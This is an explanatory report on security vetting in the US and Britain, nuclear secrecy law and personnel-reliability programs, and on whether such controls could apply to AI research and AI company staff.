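| Contractors, October to December 2025 | 227 | 156 |
| Whole government, January to March 2026 | 148 | 85 |
| Whole government, April to June 2026 (projected) | 146 | 82 |
| Government target | 75 | 40 |

Waits for security clearances fell sharply in early 2026 but were still about twice the target. Contractors waited longer than average, which matters for AI because most experts in the field work for private companies.

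In spring 2026 the investigation stage for Top Secret averaged 67 days for the fastest 90% of cases, and 82 days when the council counted every case. If both figures are right, the slowest tenth averaged (82 − 0.9 × 67) / 0.1, or about 217 days, before an adjudicator made a decision. Applicants with foreign relatives or a long history abroad are probably over-represented in that tenth, and AI research employs many such people.

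Older figures on how long clearances take are less reliable. GAO found that 86% of the timeliness data it checked from 2024 were inaccurate, and that much of what officials told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 made the process look faster than it was. Officials have since corrected the main calculation error.

### Developed Vetting in Britain

Developed Vetting is Britain's nearest equivalent to an American Top Secret clearance, for people who need frequent, unsupervised access to Top Secret material. Applicants fill in a security questionnaire and a detailed financial one, and investigators check records and speak to referees. The most distinctive part is an interview, often about three hours long, in which a vetting officer asks about family, relationships, sex, money, drink, drugs and political views. American investigators ask about many of the same things, but much of the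 American process depends on records and on the published list of conditions in SEAD 4.

The British system also puts more emphasis on how long someone has lived in the country, usually ten years for Developed Vetting, and doesn't always require citizenship. It would therefore suit some foreign-born AI researchers better, if they had lived in Britain long enough, but they would have less protection if they were refused clearance. Existing staff and contractors can appeal a refusal to an independent panel, which advises the department concerned, but job applicants generally cannot. An American contractor's new recruit can get a hearing before a judge.

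### A worked example

Anna Reid is a fictional 34-year-old American researcher who tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Her employer has won a contract to run tests on a classified network and is sponsoring her for a Top Secret clearance. Her husband, a schoolteacher, is a Brazilian citizen who lives with her in Boston. His parents live in São Paulo, where he owns a third of a small flat.

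Reid took psilocybin, the drug in "magic mushrooms", five times in her twenties and smoked cannabis most weekends until three years ago. She owns $3 million of shares in an AI company where she used to work. She is also an unpaid adviser to a London charity that publishes research on AI policy.

Reid's marriage falls under the foreign influence guideline. Close contact with a foreign relative, or sharing a home with anyone, raises a concern if it creates a heightened risk that someone could pressure or manipulate her. The adjudicator would consider which country is involved, whether it is known to target Americans for secrets, and what the relatives do for a living. Casual and infrequent contact is a mitigating factor, but she can't claim that about her husband. She can point to his job, her lifelong ties to the United States and the modest value of the flat. If she had taken Brazilian citizenship,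 that alone would not disqualify her, but hiding a Brazilian passport might.

Her drug use raises a concern whatever the state's law, because SEAD 4 uses the federal list of controlled substances. Her psilocybin use is fairly easy to mitigate because it was rare and years ago. Her cannabis use was a habit, so the adjudicator will want evidence that she has stopped. She could sign a statement promising to abstain and accepting that any future use is grounds for losing her clearance. SEAD 4 also lists avoiding drug-using friends and the places where she used drugs, which may be awkward if those friends are her colleagues. SEAD 4 sets no fixed number of years after which past use stops mattering.

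SEAD 4 lists unexplained wealth as a concern because it may have come from crime or spying. Reid can explain her $3 million with her share agreements, brokerage statements and tax returns. Her taxes are more likely to cause trouble, because company shares are complicated to report and failing to file a required return is itself a concern.

The finance guideline does not directly address the conflict of interest Reid would have if she tested models made by a company whose shares she owns. She could be entirely trustworthy with secrets and still have a reason to go easy on that company. Her employer or the agency would have to handle this separately, by making her sell the shares or keeping her away from those tests.

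Reid's role at the London charity comes under outside activities because the charity is a foreign organisation that publishes on technology that may be protected. She should report the role and let the security office decide whether it conflicts with her duties. If the office decides it does, resigning from the charity would mitigate the concern.

An adjudicator would probably approve her, perhaps with a warning about drugs. Her foreign relatives could easily put her case among the slowest tenth, so her employer shouldn't count on her having access to the classified network this year. Small changes to the facts could change the outcome.

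| Changed fact | Likely result |
|---|---|
| She still uses cannabis | Denial, because the law forbids granting a clearance to a current unlawful user and allows no waiver |
| She leaves the drug use off the form, and a friend tells the investigator | Probably denial for dishonesty, although the drug use itself was forgivable |
| She leaves it off, then corrects the form before anyone asks | Probably approval, after some hard questions |
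| Her husband's brother works for a hostile country's intelligence service | Probably denial, even if she has never met him |
| She borrowed heavily against her shares and can't repay the loan | A serious financial concern, unless she acted responsibly and has a credible plan to repay |
| She gave a reporter internal safety documents from her old company | A serious concern about how she handles protected information |

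Giving documents to a reporter is a particularly difficult case in AI safety because many people in the field admire employees who expose their companies' failings. SEAD 4 treats a company's proprietary information as protected, so adjudicators could hold the leak against Reid even though she broke no classification rule. They must consider her motive as part of the whole-person assessment, but the listed mitigating facts mostly involve accidents, poor training, corrected habits and the passage of time. Few of them apply to someone who leaked deliberately on principle. She would be in a much stronger position if she had taken the documents to a regulator through a legally protected channel.

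## How nuclear facilities control secrets and people

Controls at American nuclear facilities go beyond ordinary clearances in two ways. The law treats knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb as secret even before any official has seen it. People who work with bombs or their ingredients must also pass medical, psychological and drug checks that most holders of a Top Secret clearance never face.

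### Restricted Data

Congress created the legal category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and revised it in 1954. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what officials have declassified.

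The definition of Restricted Data covers "all" such information, whoever has it. Under Executive Order 13526, a fact stays unclassified until an official classifies it, but a new idea for a bomb is Restricted Data from the moment somebody has it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this applies even to a Princeton undergraduate who works out a design alone. A similar case occurred in 1976, when John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who described himself as below average at physics, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources and the government classified his work.

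The Atomic Energy Act punishes people who communicate, receive or tamper with Restricted Data while intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that somebody will use it to do so, but thinking of an idea that counts as Restricted Data is not a crime. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law. The 1946 version allowed the death penalty, which Congress removed in 1969.

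Congress fixed the subject matter of Restricted Data, so officials can make the category smaller but not larger. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires them to release data that people could publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the 1946 law, told colleagues that this power could only reduce the scope of the crime.

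### Q and L clearances

The Energy Department issues its own clearances, called Q and L. A Q clearance requires roughly the same investigation as a Top Secret clearance, and an L clearance is close to a Secret clearance, but people with an L clearance can't see Secret documents about bomb design.

| Information | L clearance | Q clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential Restricted Data | Yes | Yes |
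| Secret or Top Secret Restricted Data | No | Yes |
| Formerly Restricted Data, up to Secret | Yes | Yes |
| Other classified information, up to Secret | Yes | Yes |
| Other Top Secret information | No | Yes |

Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. It mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, such as their number and location, and the Energy and Defense Departments control it jointly.

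About 92,000 people held a Q clearance in April 2021, and need-to-know still limits what each of them may read.

### The Progressive case

In 1979 Howard Morland wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no clearance and had assembled the explanation from public sources and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that even if the individual facts were public, nobody had explained certain concepts together before.

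American courts very rarely allow prior restraint, in which the government blocks publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take from that case the test that the government can block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In the *Progressive* case, Judge Robert Warren thought that an article about the hydrogen bomb met this test. He issued a preliminary injunction, which bars publication until a court has fully heard the case.

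That hearing never took place. While the magazine was appealing, another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published Morland's article. No higher court has decided whether the born-secret rule violates the constitutional right to free speech.

The injunction stopped one magazine from publishing its article for about six months, but it couldn't stop others who had worked out the same thing from doing so. The lawsuit was also an attention hazard, because it showed weapons designers around the world that a magazine writer had got something important right.

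### When an AI model works out a nuclear secret

The born-secret rule may already apply to AI. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb could be communicating Restricted Data, even if it combined only public facts, as Morland did. If a company runs the model on its own servers and filters the answers, perhaps only the answers would be secret. But if anyone can download the weights and extract the information, the weights might be classified as soon as training put the information in them.

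The developer might have trouble claiming ignorance. As Zhang and Henderson read the *Progressive* ruling, the judge inferred "reason to believe" from the danger of the information, without looking closely at the publisher's intent. Several AI companies have publicly warned that their future models could help with nuclear weapons. No court has tested this theory on an AI company, and the theory relies heavily on a ruling that binds no other court.

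Company staff without clearances can't always tell whether an answer about bomb design is correct or merely plausible, so Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. According to Digi24's Romanian report *Guvernul SUA se teme că AI-ul ar putea crea o armă nucleară*, the agency tested Claude in a highly secure environment and gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for worrying conversations, then spent months adjusting it so it wouldn't flag questions about nuclear power or medical isotopes.

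This let the company use the agency's knowledge without the agency publishing it. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists supported the collaboration, but noted that such filters require a lot of trust in whoever decides what goes into them. Outsiders cannot check that choice.

### Knowing a secret and handling something dangerous

Before telling someone a secret, an employer needs to know whether that person will keep it, perhaps for decades, because they will still know it even if their clearance is later revoked. Loyalty, discretion and freedom from outside pressure matter most.

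Before letting someone work on a warhead, the employer also needs to know whether the person is sober, rested and calm that day. A loyal technician can still drop something, skip a step or have a breakdown. Barring an unfit technician prevents this harm immediately, because someone locked out of the room can't damage what is in it.

A theorist with a Q clearance who studies weapon designs at a desk must be trusted to keep secrets. An operator at a civilian power plant may never see a classified document but must be trusted not to damage the reactor. A technician who assembles warheads needs both kinds of trust.

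### The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* sets out how the Energy Department checks people in the most dangerous jobs. It covers anyone who works with nuclear explosives, and anyone who has access to, guards or transports the quantities of nuclear material that need the strictest protection. It also covers people who don't handle the material but know about weaknesses in the protection of nuclear shipments, knowledge that could help somebody seize a bomb.

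Managers can nominate other jobs for the extra checks if those jobs could cause comparable harm. They must first consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the checks unnecessary, and adopt those controls if practicable. For example, the department can rely less on each worker's character if nobody can be alone with the plutonium.

Everyone in the program needs a Q clearance, but the program can still refuse a person over a concern that clearance officials have already resolved in the person's favour. As with clearances, any doubt counts against the person.

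Certification lasts at most 12 months. Each year, a supervisor reviews the person's conduct, a doctor does a medical assessment, and security staff review the personnel file. A manager considers these results along with the drug and alcohol test results. A psychologist interviews the person annually and gives a written psychological test at the start and every third year. Some people must also pass a counterintelligence evaluation, which can include a polygraph.

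Workers take unannounced drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and also after incidents. Failing to appear within two hours counts as refusing the test. A worker with a blood-alcohol reading of 0.02% or more, a quarter of the usual American drink-driving limit, goes home and can't return to these duties for 24 hours. People who work directly with nuclear explosives can't drink in the eight hours before a scheduled shift.

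The Human Reliability Program's rule on hallucinogens is stricter than anything in SEAD 4, the guidelines for ordinary clearances. Under SEAD 4, an adjudicator could forgive Anna Reid, the fictional researcher, for taking psilocybin a few times in her twenties. Under the program, a single dose four years ago would disqualify her unless the department granted an exemption, and so would a flashback from an older dose.

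Certified workers must immediately tell the program's medical staff about any condition that needs medication or treatment. After five consecutive days of sick leave, they must see the medical staff in person before returning. They must also report colleagues whose behaviour suggests a problem. The listed signs include deceit, money trouble, uncontrolled anger, repeated absence and difficulty coping with stress.

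If a supervisor reasonably believes that someone is unreliable, the supervisor must immediately remove that person from the work and bar them from the rooms that hold the material, even with an escort. The supervisor must notify management within 24 hours, and management must explain the temporary removal to the worker in writing within five business days. Removal is a precaution, not a finding that the person is unfit, and isn't in itself grounds for cutting their pay.

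The pay rule matters because a worker who expects to lose income may hide an illness. The rule probably doesn't remove the temptation, since someone who reports depression may still spend months away from a job they love, and their colleagues will notice. Managers who decide to remove a worker permanently must give their reasons, and the worker can seek a review.

### The military programme and the two-person rule

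The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons, and the department later extended the idea to chemical and biological weapons. The program combines medical, psychological and security checks with continuous observation at work and attention to trouble at home. Losing certification isn't a punishment, and the armed forces can move the person to other duties.

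The military programme separates "critical" positions from "controlled" ones. People in critical positions, such as the crews who maintain warheads, have both access to a weapon and technical knowledge of it. People in controlled positions, such as many guards, have access but little technical knowledge, and undergo a lighter investigation. A guard could help a thief but would find it much harder to tamper with a warhead unnoticed.

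The military doesn't rely on screening alone. Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the control centres for America's land-based missiles, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

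Suppose one in every 1,000 certified people would sabotage a weapon if they could. If the military pairs people at random and they act independently, about one pair in a million consists of two saboteurs. But a saboteur might also persuade or deceive an honest partner. About two pairs in 1,000 contain at least one saboteur, so if that saboteur has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, about one pair in 5,000 could sabotage a weapon. The two-person rule still helps a great deal, particularly if supervisors change the pairs often.

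### Checks at civilian power plants

Most workers at American nuclear power plants don't need a Q or L clearance, but they may need approval to see Safeguards Information, which is protected information about a plant's security. They also need permission to enter sensitive areas without an escort. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's main rules for this access are section 73.56 and Part 26 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An executive order in May 2025 told the commission to overhaul its regulations, so the details may change.

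Under section 73.56, the plant's owner verifies the applicant's identity, looks into their employment, education, credit and character, obtains an FBI criminal-records check, and arranges a psychological assessment. Supervisors watch for changes in behaviour and review each worker annually. Workers must report their own arrests. The owner repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for those in the most sensitive jobs.

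Part 26 covers whether workers are fit for duty. Plants test people for drugs and alcohol before granting access, then at random, after accidents and when somebody's behaviour raises suspicion. Tampering with a test leads to a permanent ban. Part 26 also limits working hours for jobs such as operating the reactor, generally to 16 hours in any 24 and 72 in any week. An exhausted operator can be as dangerous as a drunk one, but a clearance investigation would have no reason to check how long somebody slept.

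### Should some AI research be born secret?

Mark and Scher offer the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, though they don't say governments should put this policy first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite the born-secret rule in support of a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards AI that is far more capable than people.

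The argument starts from the claim that some research results could help cause a catastrophe even though they aren't weapons. The draft treaty would ban training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. If researchers found a method that needed a tenth as much computing, a developer could stay under the limit and still build a model that used to take 10^25 operations. The treaty would therefore restrict research on more efficient training, faster AI chips, and spreading training across places that inspectors don't monitor. Readers who doubt that superintelligent AI would be catastrophic have little reason to accept these restrictions.

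Supporters can also point out that ordinary classification doesn't reach most of this work, because companies fund it themselves. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, complains that the best AI capabilities exist only in undisclosed models that company staff can use, which it calls a loophole in government testing. A born-secret law would cover even results that no official had heard of. But the government can influence companies without such a law. The National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit their cryptography research, and VandeHei likened the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". Such a request is much less likely to restrain a university or a company that dislikes the government.

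Another reason to classify automatically is that nobody can take back a published result, so a review a month later may be too late. For this reason, around 1940, some nuclear physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld results that could have helped Nazi Germany, before any law required it. Mark and Scher cite a finding that graphite works well in a reactor. German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Secrecy may well have mattered here, but a small group of scientists achieved it voluntarily, so the case supports holding back dangerous results more than it supports a born-secret law.

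The argument also assumes that a secret would last long enough to matter, and the history of the hydrogen bomb casts doubt on that. The United States tested one in 1952, followed by the Soviet Union with a comparable design in 1955, Britain in 1957 and China in 1967. Countries without bombs have mostly lacked plutonium or enriched uranium rather than ideas. Mark and Scher acknowledge that AI has weaker physical barriers, which they think makes secrecy both more necessary and harder to enforce.

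Suppose ten research groups outside the United States each have a 10% chance per year of discovering a method that an American company has found. The chance that at least one finds it within a year is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and the average wait is about 11 months. An American secrecy law could delay foreign groups by roughly that long, provided nobody leaked or stole the method. The delay could be worthwhile if defenders had something urgent to finish in that time. It would be much less useful to a government that wanted to prevent the technology altogether.

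The Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models have also released technical papers, each listing between 168 and 199 contributors. An American law would stop American scientists from replying in public but not from reading those papers.

The United States tried something similar with encryption, which it treated as a military export until 1996. Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. Scher and colleagues try to address this problem by proposing a treaty led by the United States and China, though they concede that it lacks political support today.

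Scher and colleagues also estimate how many people a ban would have to reach. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Governments already monitor tens of thousands of people with Q clearances, so these numbers are manageable. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue an alternative approach unnoticed.

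A born-secret law also needs a boundary that researchers can recognise without asking. "Design of atomic weapons" is a fairly clear topic, even if some cases are hard to classify. The draft treaty restricts research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence and permits work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. But a better training method found while building a medical model may improve other models too. Its discoverer would have to judge whether the improvement was material, and might face punishment for guessing wrong.

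Scher and colleagues would set up an office to answer such questions, as the NNSA does for nuclear secrets. The office could also change the definition of restricted research as the field developed. This departs sharply from the Atomic Energy Act, because McMahon's assurance was that officials couldn't expand the definition of the crime. A fixed definition would soon be out of date in AI, but letting officials change it would give them a power that Congress withheld from them over nuclear physics.

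Ordinary American rulemaking is too slow to keep a definition current. Mark and Scher describe a public comment period that usually lasts 30 to 60 days, with White House reviews of up to 90 days both before and after it. These steps can take up to 240 days, and they warn that the chance to regulate the newest model would have passed by then. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process, and some of those rules might qualify for an existing exemption for military matters. Faster rulemaking would give researchers less opportunity to object to a bad definition.

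Finally, courts would have to uphold the law. Mark and Scher think the Constitution protects academic AI research, and probably commercial research too, so classifying it would be a prior restraint. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged the licensing rules for publishing his encryption program, and a federal court sided with him, reasoning that software can be speech. No decision from that case binds courts nationwide.

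In the *Progressive* case, the government could point to what hydrogen bombs had already done in tests. Nobody can yet demonstrate the destruction that superintelligent AI would cause, and Mark and Scher say a restraint on publication would survive only with hard evidence. They hope Congress can write a law that meets this standard. That seems achievable for a short list of results with specific, provable dangers, such as a practical attack on encryption that banks still use. It is much harder for general improvements in training, which the treaty's drafters most want to restrict.

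### Which AI jobs resemble nuclear ones

AI companies could borrow the nuclear checks on people without adopting the born-secret rule. The jobs below are typical of a company that considers one of its models dangerous.

| Job | What could go wrong | Closest nuclear comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or moving model weights between data centres | Theft, or a copy left unprotected | Reliability post |
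| Switching off filters or monitoring | Misuse, or a model running without safeguards | Reliability post |
| Stopping a model in an emergency | Delay, panic or a needless shutdown | Reliability post |
| Developing a secret training method | Telling a rival or a foreign government | Knowledge post |
| Reading test answers about biological weapons | Repeating them to the wrong person | Knowledge post |
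| Testing a model with its safeguards removed | Leaking the results, or misusing the model | Both |

A company has little need to give random alcohol tests to a researcher who develops training methods but can't access the finished model's weights. It should care more about whether the researcher is discreet and whether anyone is pressuring them. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) discusses protections that affect remote work, travel and communication, some of which might need government support and years of preparation. RAND leaves each organisation to decide which insights are worth these measures.

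An engineer who can disable a model's safeguards has a job closer to a reliability post, because a single lapse in judgment could do harm. The company would want to know about sudden changes in the engineer's behaviour and would need to be able to suspend their access within minutes. It would also have to keep paying suspended engineers, or staff would hide their problems. Random drug tests are harder to justify, because software can hold a dangerous command until someone else confirms it, whereas a dropped warhead can't be undone.

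The Energy Department's rule of trying other controls first is therefore especially useful for AI companies. Software can block copying of the weights unless two people approve, limit how fast data leaves the building, and switch the filters back on after an hour. If these controls work, fewer employees need medical and psychological checks. The second approver must understand the request, as the nuclear rule requires, and must use a separate account on a separate machine. Otherwise a thief who breaks into one computer could supply both approvals.

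Theft of model weights is harder to notice than theft of plutonium. Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing what remains, but copying weights leaves the original unchanged. Because weights are information, a company also can't take them back from someone who has copied them by revoking that person's badge. The company therefore needs to check people who move weights for both the long-term loyalty required in a knowledge post and the steadiness required in a reliability post.

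## How well vetting detects untrustworthy people

Nearly everyone who applies for a clearance, or for a job guarding something dangerous, is loyal. Disloyal people are therefore hard to find, because even a fairly accurate test wrongly flags many more loyal people than it catches disloyal ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, where the base rate is the share of a group that has the trait being tested for.

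### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions. The best-known illustration of how well vetting works comes from *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council's scientific review of polygraph screening. In this hypothetical example, an agency tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The agency can set the test to fail people on slight signs of lying or only on strong ones.

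| Result | Spies, sensitive setting | Innocent, sensitive setting | Spies, strict setting | Innocent, strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 39 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8 | 9,951 |

At the sensitive setting, the test catches 8 of the 10 spies (80%), but 16% of the 9,990 innocent employees also fail. Only about 0.5% of the 1,606 people who fail are spies, so investigators must look into about 200 people for each spy they find.

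At the strict setting, only 39 innocent people fail, and about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy. But eight of the ten spies pass. Passing is very weak evidence that an employee is not a spy, since it lowers the chance only from one in 1,000 to one in 1,245.

Real polygraphs would probably do worse. The Council assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would give a more suspicious reading than a randomly chosen innocent employee 90% of the time. In all 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy, examiners asked about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. Screening examiners have to ask vaguer questions, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person.

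Spies can also train for polygraph tests. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how Cuban intelligence officers gave Ana Montes practice polygraphs in 1985. She became the top Cuba specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency and passed secrets to Cuba for 17 years.

A rate of one spy per 1,000 employees is also probably too high. Herbig counted 209 Americans involved in spying and related offences between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year, while millions of people held clearances. Nobody knows how many others escaped notice. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a million employees would include ten spies, and the sensitive test would catch eight of them and fail about 160,000 loyal people.

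Doctors have the same problem when they screen for rare diseases, so they give a more accurate second test to people who test positive on the first. The Council found no such test for lying. If the agency had a second test exactly as accurate as the polygraph, with unrelated errors, it would cut the number of innocent people flagged from 1,598 to about 256 and still flag six of the eight spies. In practice the errors would be related, because someone who gets nervous in one interview will probably get nervous in the next.

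The Council concluded that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate. Congress took a long time to decide how to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding the department's screening to ending it.

Presumably very few of the alerts from continuous vetting have anything to do with spying. Debts and arrests matter for other reasons, but an agency using the alerts to find spies has to search through many people who are just unlucky or careless.

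### Four insiders who had passed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until the FBI arrested him in 1994. He passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards*. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) reports that the agency already had records showing that he had left a briefcase of classified papers on a subway train, left Top Secret equipment unsecured in his office, and drank heavily. After one car accident in Mexico City, he was too drunk to answer the police.

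CIA security staff kept two memos about Aldrich Ames's drunkenness in a file that his supervisors apparently never saw. A routine investigation in 1983 described him as a social drinker. That September the CIA put him in charge of counterintelligence for its Soviet operations, which gave him access to every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers. A need-to-know rule would not have kept him from those files, because his job required them. Dividing the job among several people might have limited the damage he did when he later spied for the Soviets.

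A financial check would have done more to expose Ames, who paid cash for a $540,000 house on a salary of less than $70,000. He said his wife's family was rich, and the CIA apparently did not check this for some time.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off between 1979 and 2001, and at least three of the people he betrayed were executed. He had six children, went to mass every day, and had no trouble with drink, drugs or gambling, so he would have looked good to almost any investigator. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found that the FBI had reinvestigated him only once in 25 years and had never given him a polygraph or asked him for a financial disclosure form.

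Hanssen's conduct at work was much more revealing. He spent hours reading Soviet espionage files he had no reason to see, and later searched the FBI's case database for his own name and address to see whether anyone suspected him. The database could record each user's searches, but staff reviewed the records only after an allegation. When technicians found that he had tried to install password-breaking software, he said he needed it to connect a colour printer, and he faced no consequences.

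Reviewing the logs could have exposed Hanssen during his last period of spying, and a working need-to-know rule would have kept him out of many of the files. Meanwhile, the FBI had spent years investigating an innocent CIA employee.

Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computer systems for the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents in 2013. The government had renewed his clearance in 2011, after a check that officials later criticised as superficial. A better check might still have cleared him, since he acted out of opposition to the agency's surveillance rather than for money or a foreign government. He told a Hong Kong newspaper that he had taken his last job to collect evidence.

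In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that one programme Edward Snowden exposed, the mass collection of Americans' telephone records, had been unlawful. Some people therefore regard him as a whistleblower, and vetting isn't designed to tell a whistleblower from a traitor. Tighter controls on copying could have stopped him whatever his motives. After his leak, the National Security Agency required two people to be involved when an administrator moved certain data, a version of the two-person rule used to protect nuclear weapons.

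Jack Teixeira, a junior computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified information in an online chat group from about February 2022 until his arrest in April 2023. According to NBC10 Boston's *Why Did Mass. Leak Suspect Jack Teixeira Have Access to Classified Documents?*, his school had once suspended him for remarks about guns and violence, and he had repeatedly been denied a firearms licence because of local police concerns. Adjudicators still cleared him for Top Secret compartmented material.

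The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) reported that investigators had found some negative information about Teixeira but that his unit never received it. Colleagues then caught him looking at intelligence reports he didn't need, and once saw him copying something onto a sticky note. Three people knew they should report him to security officials but deliberately did not, partly because they feared the officials would "overreact".

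Many in the unit thought a clearance and a login entitled them to read anything on the network. Nobody monitored printing, and the night crew could work for hours unsupervised. Teixeira needed access to the machines to maintain them, but he didn't need to read the documents. Blocking his access to the documents or monitoring the printers would probably have limited the leak more than a stricter background check. If the sticky note incident had been properly reported in September 2022, the report would have come about four months before he started posting photographs of documents.

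Route Fifty's *FBI study* (2002) reported that after the September 11 attacks, FBI officials lifted many restrictions on the database Hanssen had exploited, apparently because they were slowing the investigation. The officials did this less than a year after his arrest and hardly consulted the bureau's own security staff. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general still found major weaknesses in the bureau's internal security, according to CBS News' *FBI's Internal Security Lacking*.

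### What studies of known spies found

The Pentagon founded the Defense Personnel Security Research Center in 1986, after the Navy radioman John Walker turned out to have spied for about two decades. The center has since compiled several studies from press reports, court cases and other public sources.

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner et al., 2019) examined 83 people convicted of taking documents or other material from the Defense Department. Only nine had sought a job, or turned down a promotion to keep their access, in order to steal, so some of the nine may have been honest when first hired. The researchers found no sign of such a plan in the other 74 cases. Most of these people therefore had no plan to steal when they were hired, so an investigator could not have found one then.

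Money was a motive for 40 of the 83, but only 21 showed any of the financial problems that clearance guidelines list. The researchers attributed the motive to greed rather than debt. Only 12 had a listed drug problem, and 12 had a listed alcohol problem. All 83 had broken the guideline on handling protected information, but this is hardly a warning sign, since stealing the information is itself a violation.

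Colleagues and friends often knew more than the investigators. In 32 cases somebody noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those somebody reported it. Twenty of the thieves had suffered a setback at work, such as a demotion, that contributed to their decision to steal. The researchers recommended training staff to recognise such signs.

However, the study has no comparison group of honest employees, so it can't show how many loyal people also worry their colleagues or resent a demotion, though probably a great many do. A much more specific sign is telling others about the theft, which a loyal person has no reason to do. Twenty-one of the 83 told someone other than an accomplice or a foreign contact.

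Vetting employees also doesn't stop people who never needed a clearance. In Herbig's sample, 62 of the 209 spies had no clearance when they began spying, including 43% of those who started after 1989. Their most common method was to work with someone who had access, as Gwendolyn Myers did when she spied for Cuba with her husband, a State Department analyst.

All of these studies leave out spies who were never caught. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992), an earlier study of 117 cases, found that those caught on their first attempt tended to be young, single and junior. Those who passed secrets were generally better educated, married and civilian. Spies who were never caught may differ from both groups, so lessons drawn from known cases may not help to find them.

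### What vetting does besides catching spies

Defenders of vetting reply that it discourages dishonest people from applying and deters misconduct by employees. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably had some deterrent effect, and that it also prompted people to confess. For example, in his polygraph test when he joined the CIA in 1962, Ames admitted that he had drunkenly "borrowed" a liquor store's delivery bicycle.

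The polygraph's deterrent effect depends on people believing that the test works. It deters staff most when they overrate it, but if managers overrate it too, they may relax other precautions.

Heuer argues in *The Insider Espionage Threat* that fear of being caught is one of the main things keeping cleared people honest. Of the Americans arrested for espionage over 20 years, 26% were caught before they had given anything away and 47% during their first year. A spy's actual chance of being caught that early is lower, because these figures exclude spies who were never caught. Heuer also credits the earliest arrests to counterintelligence operations, such as stings, rather than to background checks. None of these studies compares similar workforces with and without vetting, so the size of the deterrent effect is unknown.

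Vetting may also keep out people who would have become spies. The studies can't measure this either, because people who were refused a clearance and never had access to secrets won't appear among the convicted. Only nine of the 83 planned their thefts in advance, which might mean that few such people apply or that vetting turns most of them away.

The evidence on blackmail is similarly ambiguous. Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209 spies Herbig studied, all of whom began spying before 1980. Blackmail was one motive for five of the 83 spies that Jaros and colleagues studied. Vetting may have kept out the people most open to blackmail, or foreign agencies may rarely need to use it because so many spies volunteer.

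Governments have sometimes made people easier to blackmail. From the 1950s, the United States dismissed thousands of gay federal employees, partly on the theory that foreign agents could threaten to expose them. But the threat of dismissal gave blackmailers much of their leverage. President Bill Clinton barred discrimination based on sexual orientation in clearance decisions in 1995.

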